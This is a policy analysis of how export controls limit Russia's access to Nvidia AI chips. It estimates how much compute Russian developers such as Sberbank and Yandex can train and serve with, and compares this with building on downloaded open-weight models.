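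Some AI chips still reach Russia. Selectel, a Russian cloud company, offers H100s and H200s for rent. Nvidia announced the H100 in March 2022, a month after the American ban took effect, so any H100 in a Russian data centre got there despite the controls. Selectel also offers the RTX 4090, a powerful gaming card, and the RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card. The Insider's *Sovereign cyberpunk*, an investigation of Russian data centres, found that major Russian server companies and systems integrators still depend on Western components. Much of that demand comes from the state, since government-affiliated organisations ordered more than half of the data centres built in Russia in 2024.

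These quantities are small by international standards. *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Surpasses $122 Billion* (Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) puts global GPU server revenue at $68.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, the world spends $108 million in about three and a half hours. Russia accounts for roughly 2 percent of world economic output, and 2 percent of that quarter's revenue would be $1.4 billion. That is nearly twice TAdviser's estimate for all of 2025, which includes gaming cards. Russia would probably have bought less than its proportional share even without sanctions, but the gap is large enough to show clearly that smuggling has not given it normal access to the market.

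### Signs of a tighter supply in 2026

The flow may have shrunk sharply since 2024. Deliveries of GPU servers through parallel imports fell from thousands of units that year to tens in 2026, and the wait for a server rose from two months to six, according to *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (CNews, 2026). The item is a company press release carried by CNews, a Russian technology news site, and its figures come from Kodik, a Russian AI firm that may have a commercial interest in reporting a shortage.

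The figure for 2024 is also hard to reconcile with Yle's. Two thousand servers with eight accelerators each would contain 16,000 accelerators, worth $500 million at the lowest price in the table. That is almost five times Yle's total for the whole period. Kodik may have counted small servers with one or two cheap cards, Yle's records may omit most of the trade, or Kodik's number may be wrong.

The reported fall from thousands of servers a year to tens, a drop of at least 95 percent, is also hard to square with IntelliNews's figure that Russian use of cloud GPUs rose sixfold in the year to the first half of 2026. Cloud companies could have supported that growth by working their existing machines harder, installing servers they had bought earlier, or buying through channels that Kodik didn't count. A few dozen new servers a year could hardly have supported it for long. A fall is believable,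 and the longer wait makes it more so, but the estimate of its size comes from a single company.

Rising prices are a second, more ambiguous sign of tightening. Servers in Russia reportedly doubled in price within a year, but part of the increase is due to a worldwide shortage of memory chips caused by AI rather than to sanctions. In August 2026 CNews reported that the shortage had raised Russian server prices by a quarter in six months, before counting a rise in value-added tax. A few weeks earlier it had reported that the Russian server market had grown 30 percent in a year, to 180 billion roubles, while the number of servers stayed the same. The average server therefore cost about 30 percent more, which CNews attributed to memory and storage drives.

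These figures allow a rough separation. Suppose the doubling applies to AI servers, which would explain why it is so much larger than the rise in the market as a whole. If dearer memory and drives raised the price of an AI server by the same 30 percent as an ordinary one, then

$$\frac{2.0}{1.3} \approx 1.54$$

and something else raised it by another 54 percent. AI servers hold a lot of memory, so the memory effect may be bigger than this and the remainder smaller.

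The controls are only one possible cause of that remainder. Demand for GPU servers exceeds supply, according to the Russian computer supplier Gigant in CNews' *«Гигант — Компьютерные системы»: GPU-серверы становятся дефицитом из-за спроса на ИИ* (2026), and the shortage is worldwide. A million-dollar server in Moscow also costs almost 300 percent more than eight accelerators at the prices the Chinese networks paid ($250,000 to $270,000), partly because the top server of 2026 is a newer machine than most of those the networks bought and would cost more anywhere.

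Russia has also made its own shortage worse. CNews reported in October 2026 that an Industry Ministry order restricting component imports had led to shortages of memory and other equipment, and that data centres were affected most. The government was urgently preparing exemptions. The ministry wants Russian companies to buy Russian equipment, but there isn't enough of it. If the order made parallel import harder, then part of the fall in Kodik's figures is due to Russian policy rather than US or EU sanctions.

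The controls seem to have had some effect on servers before the memory shortage became acute. Alexander Filchenkov of Graviton, a Russian computer maker, said that the market for servers and storage systems shrank by 21 to 25 percent in 2025 because of limited access to imported components (www1.ru, *Russian gadgets are changing before our eyes*, 2026). The industry expected growth to return in 2026. His explanation is plausible, although he was describing servers of all kinds, not only those used for AI, and a manufacturer has an incentive to blame its suppliers for a bad year.

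### How diversion to China compares

The trade with Russia is much smaller than the trade with China. Grunewald describes a single network as supplying China with 240,000 chips, worth about seventy times as much as all the hardware Yle found going to Russia. The chip count comes from two people who know the woman said to have helped arrange the shipments, and some of the chips may be the same ones that Megaspeed bought.

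Most of Megaspeed's known business was renting Nvidia servers in Southeast Asian data centres to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which American rules generally allowed. The suspicion of smuggling comes mainly from an audit in late 2025, in which Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of the company's 136,000 chips. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of them, but it did not give a number. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

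If the missing 50,000 chips did go to China, they were worth about $1.7 billion, roughly sixteen times Yle's total for Russia. They would also have outnumbered the roughly 40,000 H200s that Grunewald estimates have legally entered mainland China since the United States began permitting those sales in December 2025. He thinks smuggled chips and chips rented abroad probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Nobody has produced a comparable estimate for Russia.

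Trade in AI chips on the Chinese scale leaves physical evidence, because the servers need so much data-centre capacity. One Bangkok company reportedly received about $2.5 billion of servers, which would have needed more than 100 megawatts. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of data-centre capacity in total, so it was doubtful that the servers had stayed there. This test doesn't work for Russia, because $108 million of servers would need only a little over 4 megawatts at the same ratio, which one modest data centre could supply without anyone noticing.

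The controls probably work better against Russia than against China, but Russia also has less money to spend on chips. Most Russian trade goes through one-off shipments, while the Chinese networks could place orders worth billions. A seller who will risk prosecution for a billion-dollar order may not risk it for one server, and sanctions on Russian banks make even that server hard to pay for. But China's AI companies are also much richer. Russia's entire accelerator market in 2025 was about $750 million, a tenth of the value that the largest Chinese network reportedly handled, so Russia would have bought much less even with the same smugglers.

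Weak demand can't be the whole explanation, though, because dealers keep customers waiting six months for accelerators and customers accept the wait. Some buyers who would have paid the ordinary world price evidently can't get the hardware at all, or can't afford it at the Russian price.

### The reported disruption in November 2026

Most of Russia's suppliers are registered in China, so disruptions in the Chinese black market should soon affect Russia. Citing the hardware news outlet and YouTube channel Gamers Nexus, RBC-Ukraine reports that this happened in November 2026, when the supply routes that had brought H100s and H200s to Russia through China broke down. Chinese intermediaries reportedly ran short of domestic stock and urgently tried to order from an independent American company, which refused because it feared prosecution.

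The disruption coincided with the temporary departure of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, during a scandal over the company's dealings with Megaspeed, which makes the report plausible. On 17 November Nvidia's acting head, Colette Kress, said the company would no longer sell H200s to China, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA больше не будет продавать Китаю ускорители H200* (2026). The same day, Nvidia announced a committee to oversee its compliance with export controls. Late in the month it reportedly told its suppliers to halt all server shipments while it rechecked them for export compliance, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halts All Server Shipments for Export Compliance Re-Checks*, which cites Nikkei Asia. With fewer chips entering China, Chinese AI companies would compete harder for the chips already there, and they can outbid most Russians.

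However, Nvidia didn't aim any of these measures at Russia, and the account of the broken supply channels comes from a single investigation. Refused orders show that some intermediaries were short of stock at the time, but not how many accelerators had been reaching Russia through them or whether they soon found another source.

TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a reseller, nervous about a new American rule, offering Russian buyers servers with accelerators more advanced than the H200. Resellers can advertise machines that they don't have or can't deliver, so the offer is weak evidence of supply. But it suggests that at least one reseller still thought Russian customers were worth the risk.

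## What models that hardware can train

A Russian company with a few thousand data-centre accelerators in one building could train a good large language model, though one far smaller than the largest models of 2026. Russia might import that many accelerators in a year, but they go to many buyers.

### From chips to a training run

The size of the run that a cluster can complete, in FLOP, is

$$C = N \times P \times u \times t$$

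where $N$ is the number of chips, $P$ is the peak speed of each chip in operations per second, $u$ is the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice, and $t$ is the length of the run in seconds. For 3,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40 percent of their peak,

$$C = 3{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times (90 \times 86{,}400) \approx 9 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

DeepSeek-V3 is a good comparison because it performed about as well as the leading closed models of December 2024 and its developers published unusually full figures. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.788 million GPU hours (a GPU hour is one chip running for one hour) on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. The H800 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but has slower connections to other chips. Three thousand chips supply 6.48 million GPU hours in 90 days, so they could repeat DeepSeek's full run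 in about 39 days.

The same figures provide a check on the 40 percent. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its parameters sit in separate groups, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. It has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and only those 37 billion count in the rule of six operations per parameter per token. The main stage of training used 14.8 trillion tokens and therefore took about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. DeepSeek spent 2.664 million GPU hours on it, so each chip averaged 34 percent of an H100's usual peak. A less skilled team would do worse, but even at 25 percent the 3,000 chips could complete a run nearly twice the size of V3's.

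A laboratory short of chips can also train for longer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. But a run of a year or more ties up the cluster and produces a model whose design is at least a year old.

### The distance to the largest runs

The largest training run on public record is that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which Epoch AI estimates used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. The 3,000 H100s would need 13 years to match it. Matching it in 90 days would take about 160,000 H100s, which a buyer acquiring 3,000 a year would need more than 50 years to collect. Epoch also finds that the training compute of frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Some runs of late 2026 are probably larger than Grok 4's, but developers rarely publish the figures.

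The gap between data centres is even wider. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected Colossus 2, a site in Tennessee, to be capable of more than 40 such runs a month by the end of 2026. GPT-4 took roughly $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train, so 40 runs a month would be about 250 times what the hypothetical Russian cluster of 3,000 H100s can do. Colossus 2 is now the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of its capacity. Even Horinger would have nearly 20 times the capacity of the Russian cluster.

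### Work outside the final run

At a rental price of $2 per GPU hour, V3's training cost $5.6 million. DeepSeek warns that this excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Before a large run, a laboratory trains many smaller models to find out which design and which mixture of text give the best results. A laboratory that can't afford these experiments has to guess or copy. Sberbank has copied a good deal. GigaChat 4, its newest model, uses a DeepSeek method for handling long texts, and its predecessor used another. Copying saves compute, but a developer that waits for others to publish their methods will usually stay behind them.

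Training runs also fail, though V3's was remarkably smooth and DeepSeek never had to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model. If a team with 3,000 chips had to go back a week, it would lose about 500,000 GPU hours, nearly a fifth of the total used to train V3.

Making training data also takes compute. The corpus for Sberbank's GigaChat 3 Ultra included about 5.5 trillion tokens of synthetic text, which AI models had written or reworked. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a third of what training on it takes. If a model with 36 billion active parameters wrote all 5.5 trillion tokens, that took $4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, or an eighth of V3's training run. The share of chip time would be larger, because chips usually run further below their peak speed when they generate text than when they train.

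Reinforcement learning has become a major use of compute since V3. A model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the successful ones more likely. DeepSeek used only 5,000 GPU hours for V3's post-training, the final stage, which included reinforcement learning. Frontier developers now use far more because the method improves reasoning and long multi-step work. Sberbank adopted the method late. *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, the description Sberbank published with the model of that name in 2026, presents reinforcement learning during live generation as the release's main addition.

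When Epoch AI compared research spending with final runs at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, it assumed that companies spend a model's research compute several months before its release. The experiments for one model therefore compete for chips with the training of the previous one. The 90-day calculation partly allows for this by leaving the cluster free for other work during the other three quarters of the year. Multiplying the result by four, to $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, would overstate the size of the model that a Russian company with 3,000 chips could train every year.

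### Why scattered chips are worth less

V3's experts sit on different servers, so every token's data has to travel between servers many times. DeepSeek found that the chips would have spent about as long communicating as calculating, so its engineers rewrote the software to do both at once. They could do this because fast cables and switches connected all 2,048 chips. A Russian company that obtains accelerators through a dealer still has to find the network equipment, much of which Nvidia also makes.

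Distance makes the problem far worse. Suppose a company trains a 700-billion-parameter model at two sites, each with a full copy. After each step, the sites have to exchange their proposed changes to the parameters, which come to about 1.4 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. That takes 19 minutes on a 10-gigabit line, while the calculations for one step of a run like V3's take about 20 seconds. Engineers can compress the changes and exchange them less often, and Epoch AI mentions spreading training across more clusters as an option for developers that need more chips. But those developers would be joining large clusters, which would be much easier than joining hundreds of single servers that belong to different companies.

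Mixing different chips also wastes computing power. If a company with 2,000 H100s and 1,000 A100s gives every chip an equal share of the work, the H100s finish in a third of the time and then wait. The cluster runs at the speed of 3,000 A100s, or about 1,000 H100s, so the company would train faster on the H100s alone. It could instead give the A100s less work, but then its engineers would have to rebalance the system whenever a new batch of chips arrived.

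Large clusters also break down often. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024. At the same rate per chip, a 90-day run on 3,000 H100s would stop about 130 times, or once every 17 hours. Most stops are short if the operator has spare parts. A Russian operator with no valid warranty and a six-month wait for a new server has to hold chips in reserve or take them from other machines.

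Owners of these accelerators can also earn money by using them to answer users' requests. Running one eight-bit copy of GigaChat 4 takes 16 H100s, so a hundred copies would take 1,600, probably about as many as Sberbank needed to train it. Most Russian customers don't want giant clusters. Large buyers and makers of AI hardware interviewed by CNews between July and September 2026 described demand mainly for balanced systems that run finished models and agents. A dealer with a few servers to sell will find more buyers for inference than for training.

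### The size and age of Russian clusters

Before the invasion, Yandex had built three supercomputers and Sberbank two. The processor core counts that the companies reported to the TOP500 in November 2021 imply that Yandex's machines had about 3,700 A100s in total and Sberbank's newer machine had about 800. Sberbank's older machine, Christofari, used V100s, the generation before the A100. In AI arithmetic, Yandex's A100s were equivalent to about 1,200 H100s and Sberbank's to about 250.

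At 40 percent of peak, Yandex's three machines together could have completed a run slightly larger than V3's in 90 days, if anyone could have made them work as one system. The largest, Chervonenkis, would have needed about six and a half months to complete a run of V3's size alone. So Russia had enough hardware before the war to train a model of V3's size slowly, although in 2021 nobody knew how to train such a good model with that much compute.

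Much less is known about Russia's current hardware. The Reuters story carried by AsiaOne in November 2026 said that Russia's training supercomputers date from before the war. It described their chips only as older Nvidia versions and did not say how many there were. It also said that Russian companies keep information about their data centres confidential.

Sberbank is unlikely to have trained its recent models on old machines alone. By the rule of six operations, GigaChat 4 took about $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Sberbank's 800 A100s would have needed 19 months for that, and the bank released two other large models in the same year. Sberbank also trained GigaChat 3.5 Ultra entirely in FP8, an eight-bit number format. The H100 was Nvidia's first data-centre chip to support FP8 arithmetic, and the format gives little speed advantage on an A100. The GigaChat team listed 32 H100s when it submitted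 an earlier model, GigaChat 3.1 Ultra, to MERA, a Russian benchmark. The team used those chips to run the test and may not have used them for training, but the listing shows that it had access to H100s.

The most likely explanation is that Reuters was right about the well-known supercomputers and that Sberbank also trains on newer chips it has not announced, which it may own or rent. DeepSeek's efficiency gives a rough idea of how many. DeepSeek used 180,000 GPU hours per trillion tokens to train V3. GigaChat 4 has slightly more active parameters and trained on 20 trillion tokens, so a similar run would take about 4 million GPU hours, or about 1,850 H100-class chips for three months or 920 for six. Sberbank's engineers were probably less efficient than DeepSeek's, in which case it would have needed more. An estimate of one to two thousand chips, perhaps somewhat more, is consistent with the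 import evidence, though it is based on the model's published size rather than any record of the machines.

The reported cost is also consistent with expensive hardware. Experts estimate that GigaChat 4 cost 4 billion to 6 billion roubles (about $50 million to $70 million) to develop, according to Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представит крупнейшую российскую языковую модель в конце ноября* (2026). At DeepSeek's $2 per GPU hour, 4 million GPU hours would cost $8 million. Salaries, data and experiments must explain some of the difference, and Russian chip prices may also explain some.

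### What Sberbank and Yandex have trained

GigaChat 4, which Sberbank released on 26 November 2026, is the largest test of what Russian hardware can do. *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the model has 708 billion parameters and uses about 41 billion for each token. Sberbank nearly doubled the training text from the previous generation's 11 trillion tokens. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra had 28 billion active parameters, so with the increases in both parameters and text, the new run used about 2.7 times as much compute.

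Sberbank borrowed parts of the design from DeepSeek, which is different from starting with another company's trained parameters. It also published copies of both models saved at intermediate stages of training, which let outsiders follow how each developed. Such a history would be hard to fake for a company that had adapted a finished foreign model.

The scores in Sberbank's technical report vary enormously by test:

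| Test | Task | GigaChat 4 | Other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Completing jobs through a computer's command line | 71.3 | DeepSeek V4.1: 61.8; GLM-5.3: 71.7; Mistral Large 4: 77.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Hard academic questions | 23.9 | DeepSeek V4.1: 43.4 |
| DeepSWE | Long software projects | 35.4 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 74.3 |

The last row comes from *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4* (Faisal, 2026), and the others from Antipov. GigaChat 4 scored 80.9 on SWE-bench Verified, an older test of fixing real software bugs. That score and the Terminal-Bench result suggest that Sberbank has caught up with the best Chinese developers, but the other two tests suggest that it is still well behind. Harder tests probably give a more accurate picture, because developers have had years to prepare their models for the familiar ones.

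Sberbank rates GigaChat 4 more favorably. In its press release, ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026), GigaChat 4 ties DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for first place in general tasks, with 87 points each. It also comes first in Russian conversation, with 86 points to 82 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. But Sberbank chose the tests and the competitors, and Faisal points out that it left out the strongest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8. No outside evaluator had tested GigaChat 4 by 28 November.

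Scores can also vary greatly with the model version and test set-up. Sberbank reported a SWE-bench Verified score of 42.6 for GigaChat 3.5 Ultra at release, but its November report lists 64.7 for the same generation. The higher score probably belongs to the reasoning version, which works through a problem at length before answering. Sberbank offered that version as a separate model until GigaChat 4.

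MERA is the closest thing to an outside test of the earlier models, although Sberbank is a member of the AI Alliance, the industry association behind it. MERA's *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026) records an overall score of 0.361 on programming tasks in March 2026. Sberbank reports that GigaChat 3.5 scored 67.3 on MERA's text tasks and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 61.7. The Russian models seem to do best in Russian, which matters for meeting the lower standard of a competitive national model.

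Yandex's open models are older and much smaller. In June 2022 Yandex released YaLM 100B, a model with 100 billion parameters that it had trained for 65 days on 800 A100s. In February 2025 it released YandexGPT 5 Lite, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. That training run took about $7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, which 3,000 H100s could complete in a week. Neither model is a reliable guide to what Yandex can train now, and a company may keep its best models closed for commercial reasons.

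### How far behind, and whether the gap has grown

Comparing GigaChat 4 with older American models gives a rough measure of the delay. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80.9 on SWE-bench Verified in November 2025, a year before GigaChat 4 did. Grok 4 scored about 25 on Humanity's Last Exam without tools in July 2025, slightly more than GigaChat 4 scored 16 months later. The companies ran these tests differently, so the lag of 12 to 16 months is approximate, and it may be longer on DeepSWE.

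The lag behind Chinese developers is shorter and may have narrowed during 2026. Sberbank compared GigaChat 3.1 Ultra with DeepSeek V3-0324, a March 2025 model that was then about a year old. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra averaged 60.1 across Sberbank's tests, against 61.0 for DeepSeek V3.2, released in December 2025. The second comparison fits Gref's estimate of a lag of about six months, although GigaChat 4's weak results on the harder tests suggest the lag is longer.

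Russia has fallen further behind in training compute since 2022. YaLM 100B took about $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, less than OpenAI had used for GPT-3 two years earlier. GigaChat 4 took less than GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in the summer of 2022, so the lag has grown from about two years to more than four. Each year over that period, the largest known Russian run has roughly doubled in size, while the largest runs elsewhere have grown about fivefold. GigaChat 4's run was about a hundredth the size of Grok 4's.

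It is much harder to tell whether the gap in capability has also widened, because no single benchmark was useful for both the models of 2022 and those of 2026. A model with a hundredth of Grok 4's training compute that reaches similar scores 16 months later has gained a great deal from better methods, many of which Chinese developers published, but those methods don't remove the need for chips. *GigaChat Family* (2025), by Sberbank's developers, gives the compute required as the main reason for the limited development of models designed for Russian. The passage doesn't mention sanctions, and developers of models for other languages could make the same complaint, but it is some evidence that the GigaChat team considered hardware a more serious obstacle than data or ideas.

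## What open-weight models replace

A Russian company that can't assemble a training cluster can download a model from a developer that did. The best argument that chip controls matter little starts from this fact and has three premises:

1. Good models are free to download.
2. Adapting one costs a small fraction of what it cost to train.
3. Most uses in the economy and the state need nothing more than an adapted model.

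If all of these claims are true, the controls keep Russia from doing something it doesn't need to do. None is obviously false, and the evidence that models are free and cheap to adapt is strong. The argument is weaker on use, because running a downloaded model still requires chips.

### How good the free models are

The best open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed models, which developers keep on their own servers and sell access to. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that puts models from different years on one scale. It measures each open model's lag as the number of days since the public could first use a closed model that scored as well. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model. Epoch AI, using a different index, put the average lag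 in early 2026 at four months.

Open models used to be much further behind closed ones. The research firm SemiAnalysis combined four scores into one for each period. In 2023, Meta's open model Llama 2 scored 39.9 and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. By December 2024, the open model DeepSeek-V3 had reached 94.1 and OpenAI's closed GPT-4o 95.5.

The lag is probably longer than three months, though. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months where the test questions were public but 8 to 10 months where they were secret. Models can score higher on public tests because developers deliberately prepare for them or because the questions end up in the training data. Raschka also notes that the closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

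The lag is longer for hacking and cyber defence, which matter to a state at war. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the best open-weight model, China's GLM-5.3, matches closed models from six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of four to seven months for the previous version, GLM-5.2, and noted that earlier open models had trailed by six to ten months. Its American counterpart, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" in cyber than the strongest closed American models.

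All these lags are shorter than the 12 to 16 months by which GigaChat 4 trails American models. The tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a Russian company gets a better model by downloading an open-weight one than by waiting for Sberbank to train one. Free models are good enough for nearly every purpose except competing at the frontier.

### What adaptation costs

Companies adapt a downloaded model in three main ways, and usually combine them:

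- **Continued pretraining** resumes the original training on new text. The model starts with the parameters it already has, so it keeps most of what it learned.
- **Fine-tuning** uses a much smaller collection of sample requests and good answers to teach the model how to respond.
- **Distillation** gets those answers from a stronger model, the teacher, so that the smaller one learns to imitate it.

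T-Bank has used all three. Its *T-pro-it-1.0* started from a model in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, and the first stage of continued pretraining used 100 billion tokens, mostly Russian web pages, books and code. For its successor, the bank's developers documented the process in unusual detail in *T-pro 2.0* (2025). They started from Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters and which Alibaba had trained on about 36 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, Alibaba's training run took

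$$6 \times (3.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (3.6 \times 10^{13}) \approx 6.9 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

T-Bank then trained the model on another 40 billion tokens, 1/900 of the number used in its earlier training, and fine-tuned it for nine hours on 32 H100s. The first two rows below assume the chips run at 40 percent of their peak.

| Stage | Amount of training | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba trains Qwen3-32B | 36 trillion tokens | about 4.8 million |
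| T-Bank continues the training | 40 billion tokens | about 5,300 |
| T-Bank fine-tunes the result | 9 hours on 32 H100s | 288 |

Those 32 H100s could do the continued training in a week. They would need 17 years to train the base model.

The table leaves out the compute used to make the data. T-Bank had Qwen3-235B, a larger Alibaba model, rewrite the final answer in each example of the 40-billion-token collection. For fine-tuning, Qwen3-235B or DeepSeek-V3 wrote eight candidate answers to each of 468,000 requests, and a separate model trained to grade answers chose among them. If Qwen3-235B wrote all 40 billion tokens at a thousand tokens per second on each chip, that took 11,000 H100 hours, twice as many as the training. The whole project might then have used 20,000 H100 hours, not counting experiments, which is still less than half a percent of the compute Alibaba used for the base model.

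Adaptation improved the model's Russian but did little for its reasoning. In T-Bank's own tests, its score rose from 0.582 to 0.66 on MERA and from 84 to 91 on a test of Russian conversation. On a Russian translation of a hard mathematics competition, T-pro 2.0 scored 0.704 and the unadapted Qwen3-32B scored 0.706. GigaChat 2 Max, then one of Sberbank's best models, scored 0.102. By starting from Qwen3, T-Bank gained a mathematical ability that Sberbank had not managed to train into its own model, though some of the difference comes from the long reasoning that Qwen3 models can do before answering.

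T-pro 2.0's developers did no special work on agentic tasks, which a model carries out in many steps using software tools. They expected it to be no better at these tasks than its base model, Qwen3-32B, and possibly slightly worse. Developers who adapt an open-weight model mostly get the abilities it already has, and have to wait for the next release to get much more.

### Russian products on foreign foundations

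T-Bank is typical of Russian developers. In the tests that identified Qwen as the basis of T-Bank's and MTS's models, Novaya Gazeta also traced BerryLM, from the online retailer Wildberries, and Yandex's Alice AI to Qwen, according to IntelliNews. GigaChat was the only exception. Yandex had acknowledged using Qwen, explaining in its documentation that training Alice AI from the parameters of Qwen3-235B took "an order of magnitude less time" than starting from random numbers. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba used $4.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train Qwen3-235B, so Yandex avoided a training run about as large as Sberbank's for GigaChat 4.

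GigaChat's independence limited its abilities. In the same tests, it could not solve some fairly basic tasks, although Novaya Gazeta ran the tests before GigaChat 4 came out.

Yandex has since gone back to training from scratch. In November 2026 it released a model with 80 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are used for each token. According to the technical report, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), Yandex started from random parameters, and the whole project took about six months, including rebuilding the training data. Yandex reports that the new model beats its Qwen-based predecessor in factual knowledge, mathematics, programming and long documents, with a seventh of the active parameters. Yandex ran these tests itself, on a base model rather than a finished assistant, but they do show that it can still train models, at least small ones.

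Russian customers also use foreign models directly. On Yandex AI Studio, a cloud platform for businesses, Yandex's own models processed only 54 percent of tokens in the first half of 2026, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). Qwen processed 21.2 percent, DeepSeek 13.5 percent and GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, 7.5 percent. The platform's head said that use of Chinese models had grown more than fivefold in a year. Yandex's 54 percent probably includes models that it built from Qwen.

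Russian AI products also rely on ordinary software from abroad. The first AI assistant for civil servants to be listed on Russia's official software register runs on Ollama and ChromaDB, two open-source programs by American developers, according to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media.

### Whether most users need more

For most customers, an adapted model is good enough. The large Russian buyers CNews interviewed choose a system to suit a business task, a workload and rules about where data may be stored. Industrial companies use AI to tune production, spot defects with cameras and service machines when they need it instead of on a fixed schedule, and these tasks don't require the best model in the world.

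Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that open and closed models could both do tasks that would take a skilled person less than roughly eight hours, but closed models were better at tasks of eight to twelve hours. Mozilla estimates that open models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. Few Russian companies are likely to have given AI tasks that would take a person a full working day, so most would not notice the difference yet.

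That boundary moves, however. Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, describes enormous savings once an open model can do a given task, but points out that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. A company that only wants to sort invoices can stop upgrading, but a software company has to keep upgrading if its foreign competitors use better models.

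### The chips that a download doesn't supply

Even if most uses need only an adapted model, inference still takes compute. Suppose a Russian company wants to offer an assistant based on Qwen3-235B to ten million people a day, a modest national service in a country of over 140 million.

The model has to fit in memory. Its parameters take up about 470 gigabytes in the usual sixteen-bit format and 236 gigabytes in eight-bit, based on the sizes in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, so it can hold the eight-bit version with plenty of room for the running record the software keeps of each conversation.

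The number of servers depends on how much text people want. If $U$ people a day each ask for $q$ answers of $k$ tokens, the busiest moments need $p$ times the average output, and each accelerator writes $s$ tokens a second, the company needs

$$N = \frac{U \times q \times k \times p}{86{,}400 \times s}$$

accelerators. Ten answers of 500 tokens each and a peak of 2.5 times the average are reasonable guesses. For $s$, take a thousand tokens a second. This is only about 4 percent of an H100's theoretical speed for a model with 22 billion active parameters, because the chip spends most of its time fetching parameters from memory instead of calculating with them. Then

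$$N = \frac{10^7 \times 10 \times 500 \times 2.5}{86{,}400 \times 1{,}000} \approx 1{,}450$$

T-Bank's public demonstration of T-pro 2.0, which runs on one H100 and supports about 20 users at once, provides a check on this estimate. If answers arrive at 40 tokens a second, each person in the example waits about two minutes a day, and roughly 36,000 people are waiting at the busiest moments. Serving them at 20 per chip would take 1,800 H100s. T-pro 2.0 is a different model, but the two estimates are close enough to suggest that the example requires roughly one to two thousand chips.

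Sberbank probably needed about as many chips to train GigaChat 4, but only for a few months. The company in the example needs its 1,450 for as long as people use the assistant. Because it downloads the model, it doesn't have to build one large cluster, but it still has to acquire about the same number of chips to run it. Those chips can be in different places and arrive a few at a time, which suits the way chips enter Russia.

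Many current models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, which greatly increases the compute needed to serve them. If the assistant writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before each 500-token answer, it produces eleven times as much text, and the company needs about 16,000 H100s. Even if 3,000 accelerators reached Russia each year and the company could buy them all, it would take more than five years to acquire that many.

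Agents use even more compute. An agent writing 50 tokens a second produces 500,000 tokens in just under three hours. If only 1 percent of the ten million users gave an agent one such job a day, the original service's output would double and it would need another 1,450 chips. The number of chips could be higher, because an agent also has to read files, web pages and the results of its earlier steps.

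A better model usually needs more compute to run. Ergo uses 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion parameters for each token, two and a half times as many as Qwen3-235B. If speed fell in proportion, the basic service would need about 3,600 H100s. Ergo's parameters alone would fill the memory of 14 H100s in eight-bit form.

Companies can reduce these numbers in several ways. T-Bank replaced 34,000 rarely used entries in Qwen's vocabulary with Russian ones, which cut the tokens needed for a typical Russian word from 3.12 to 2.38. It also trained a small helper model that predicts the next few tokens for the large one to check, which made T-pro 2.0 generate text 1.85 times as fast. A company can also choose a smaller model, such as Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba released in August 2026. It takes up about 31 gigabytes in eight-bit form, so it fits on a single RTX 6000 Pro, the workstation card that Selectel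 rents out. Alexander Vedyakhin of Sberbank, quoted by UNITED24 Media, expects a general shift to smaller, specialised models, since users want their problems solved at a clear price and don't care about parameter counts.

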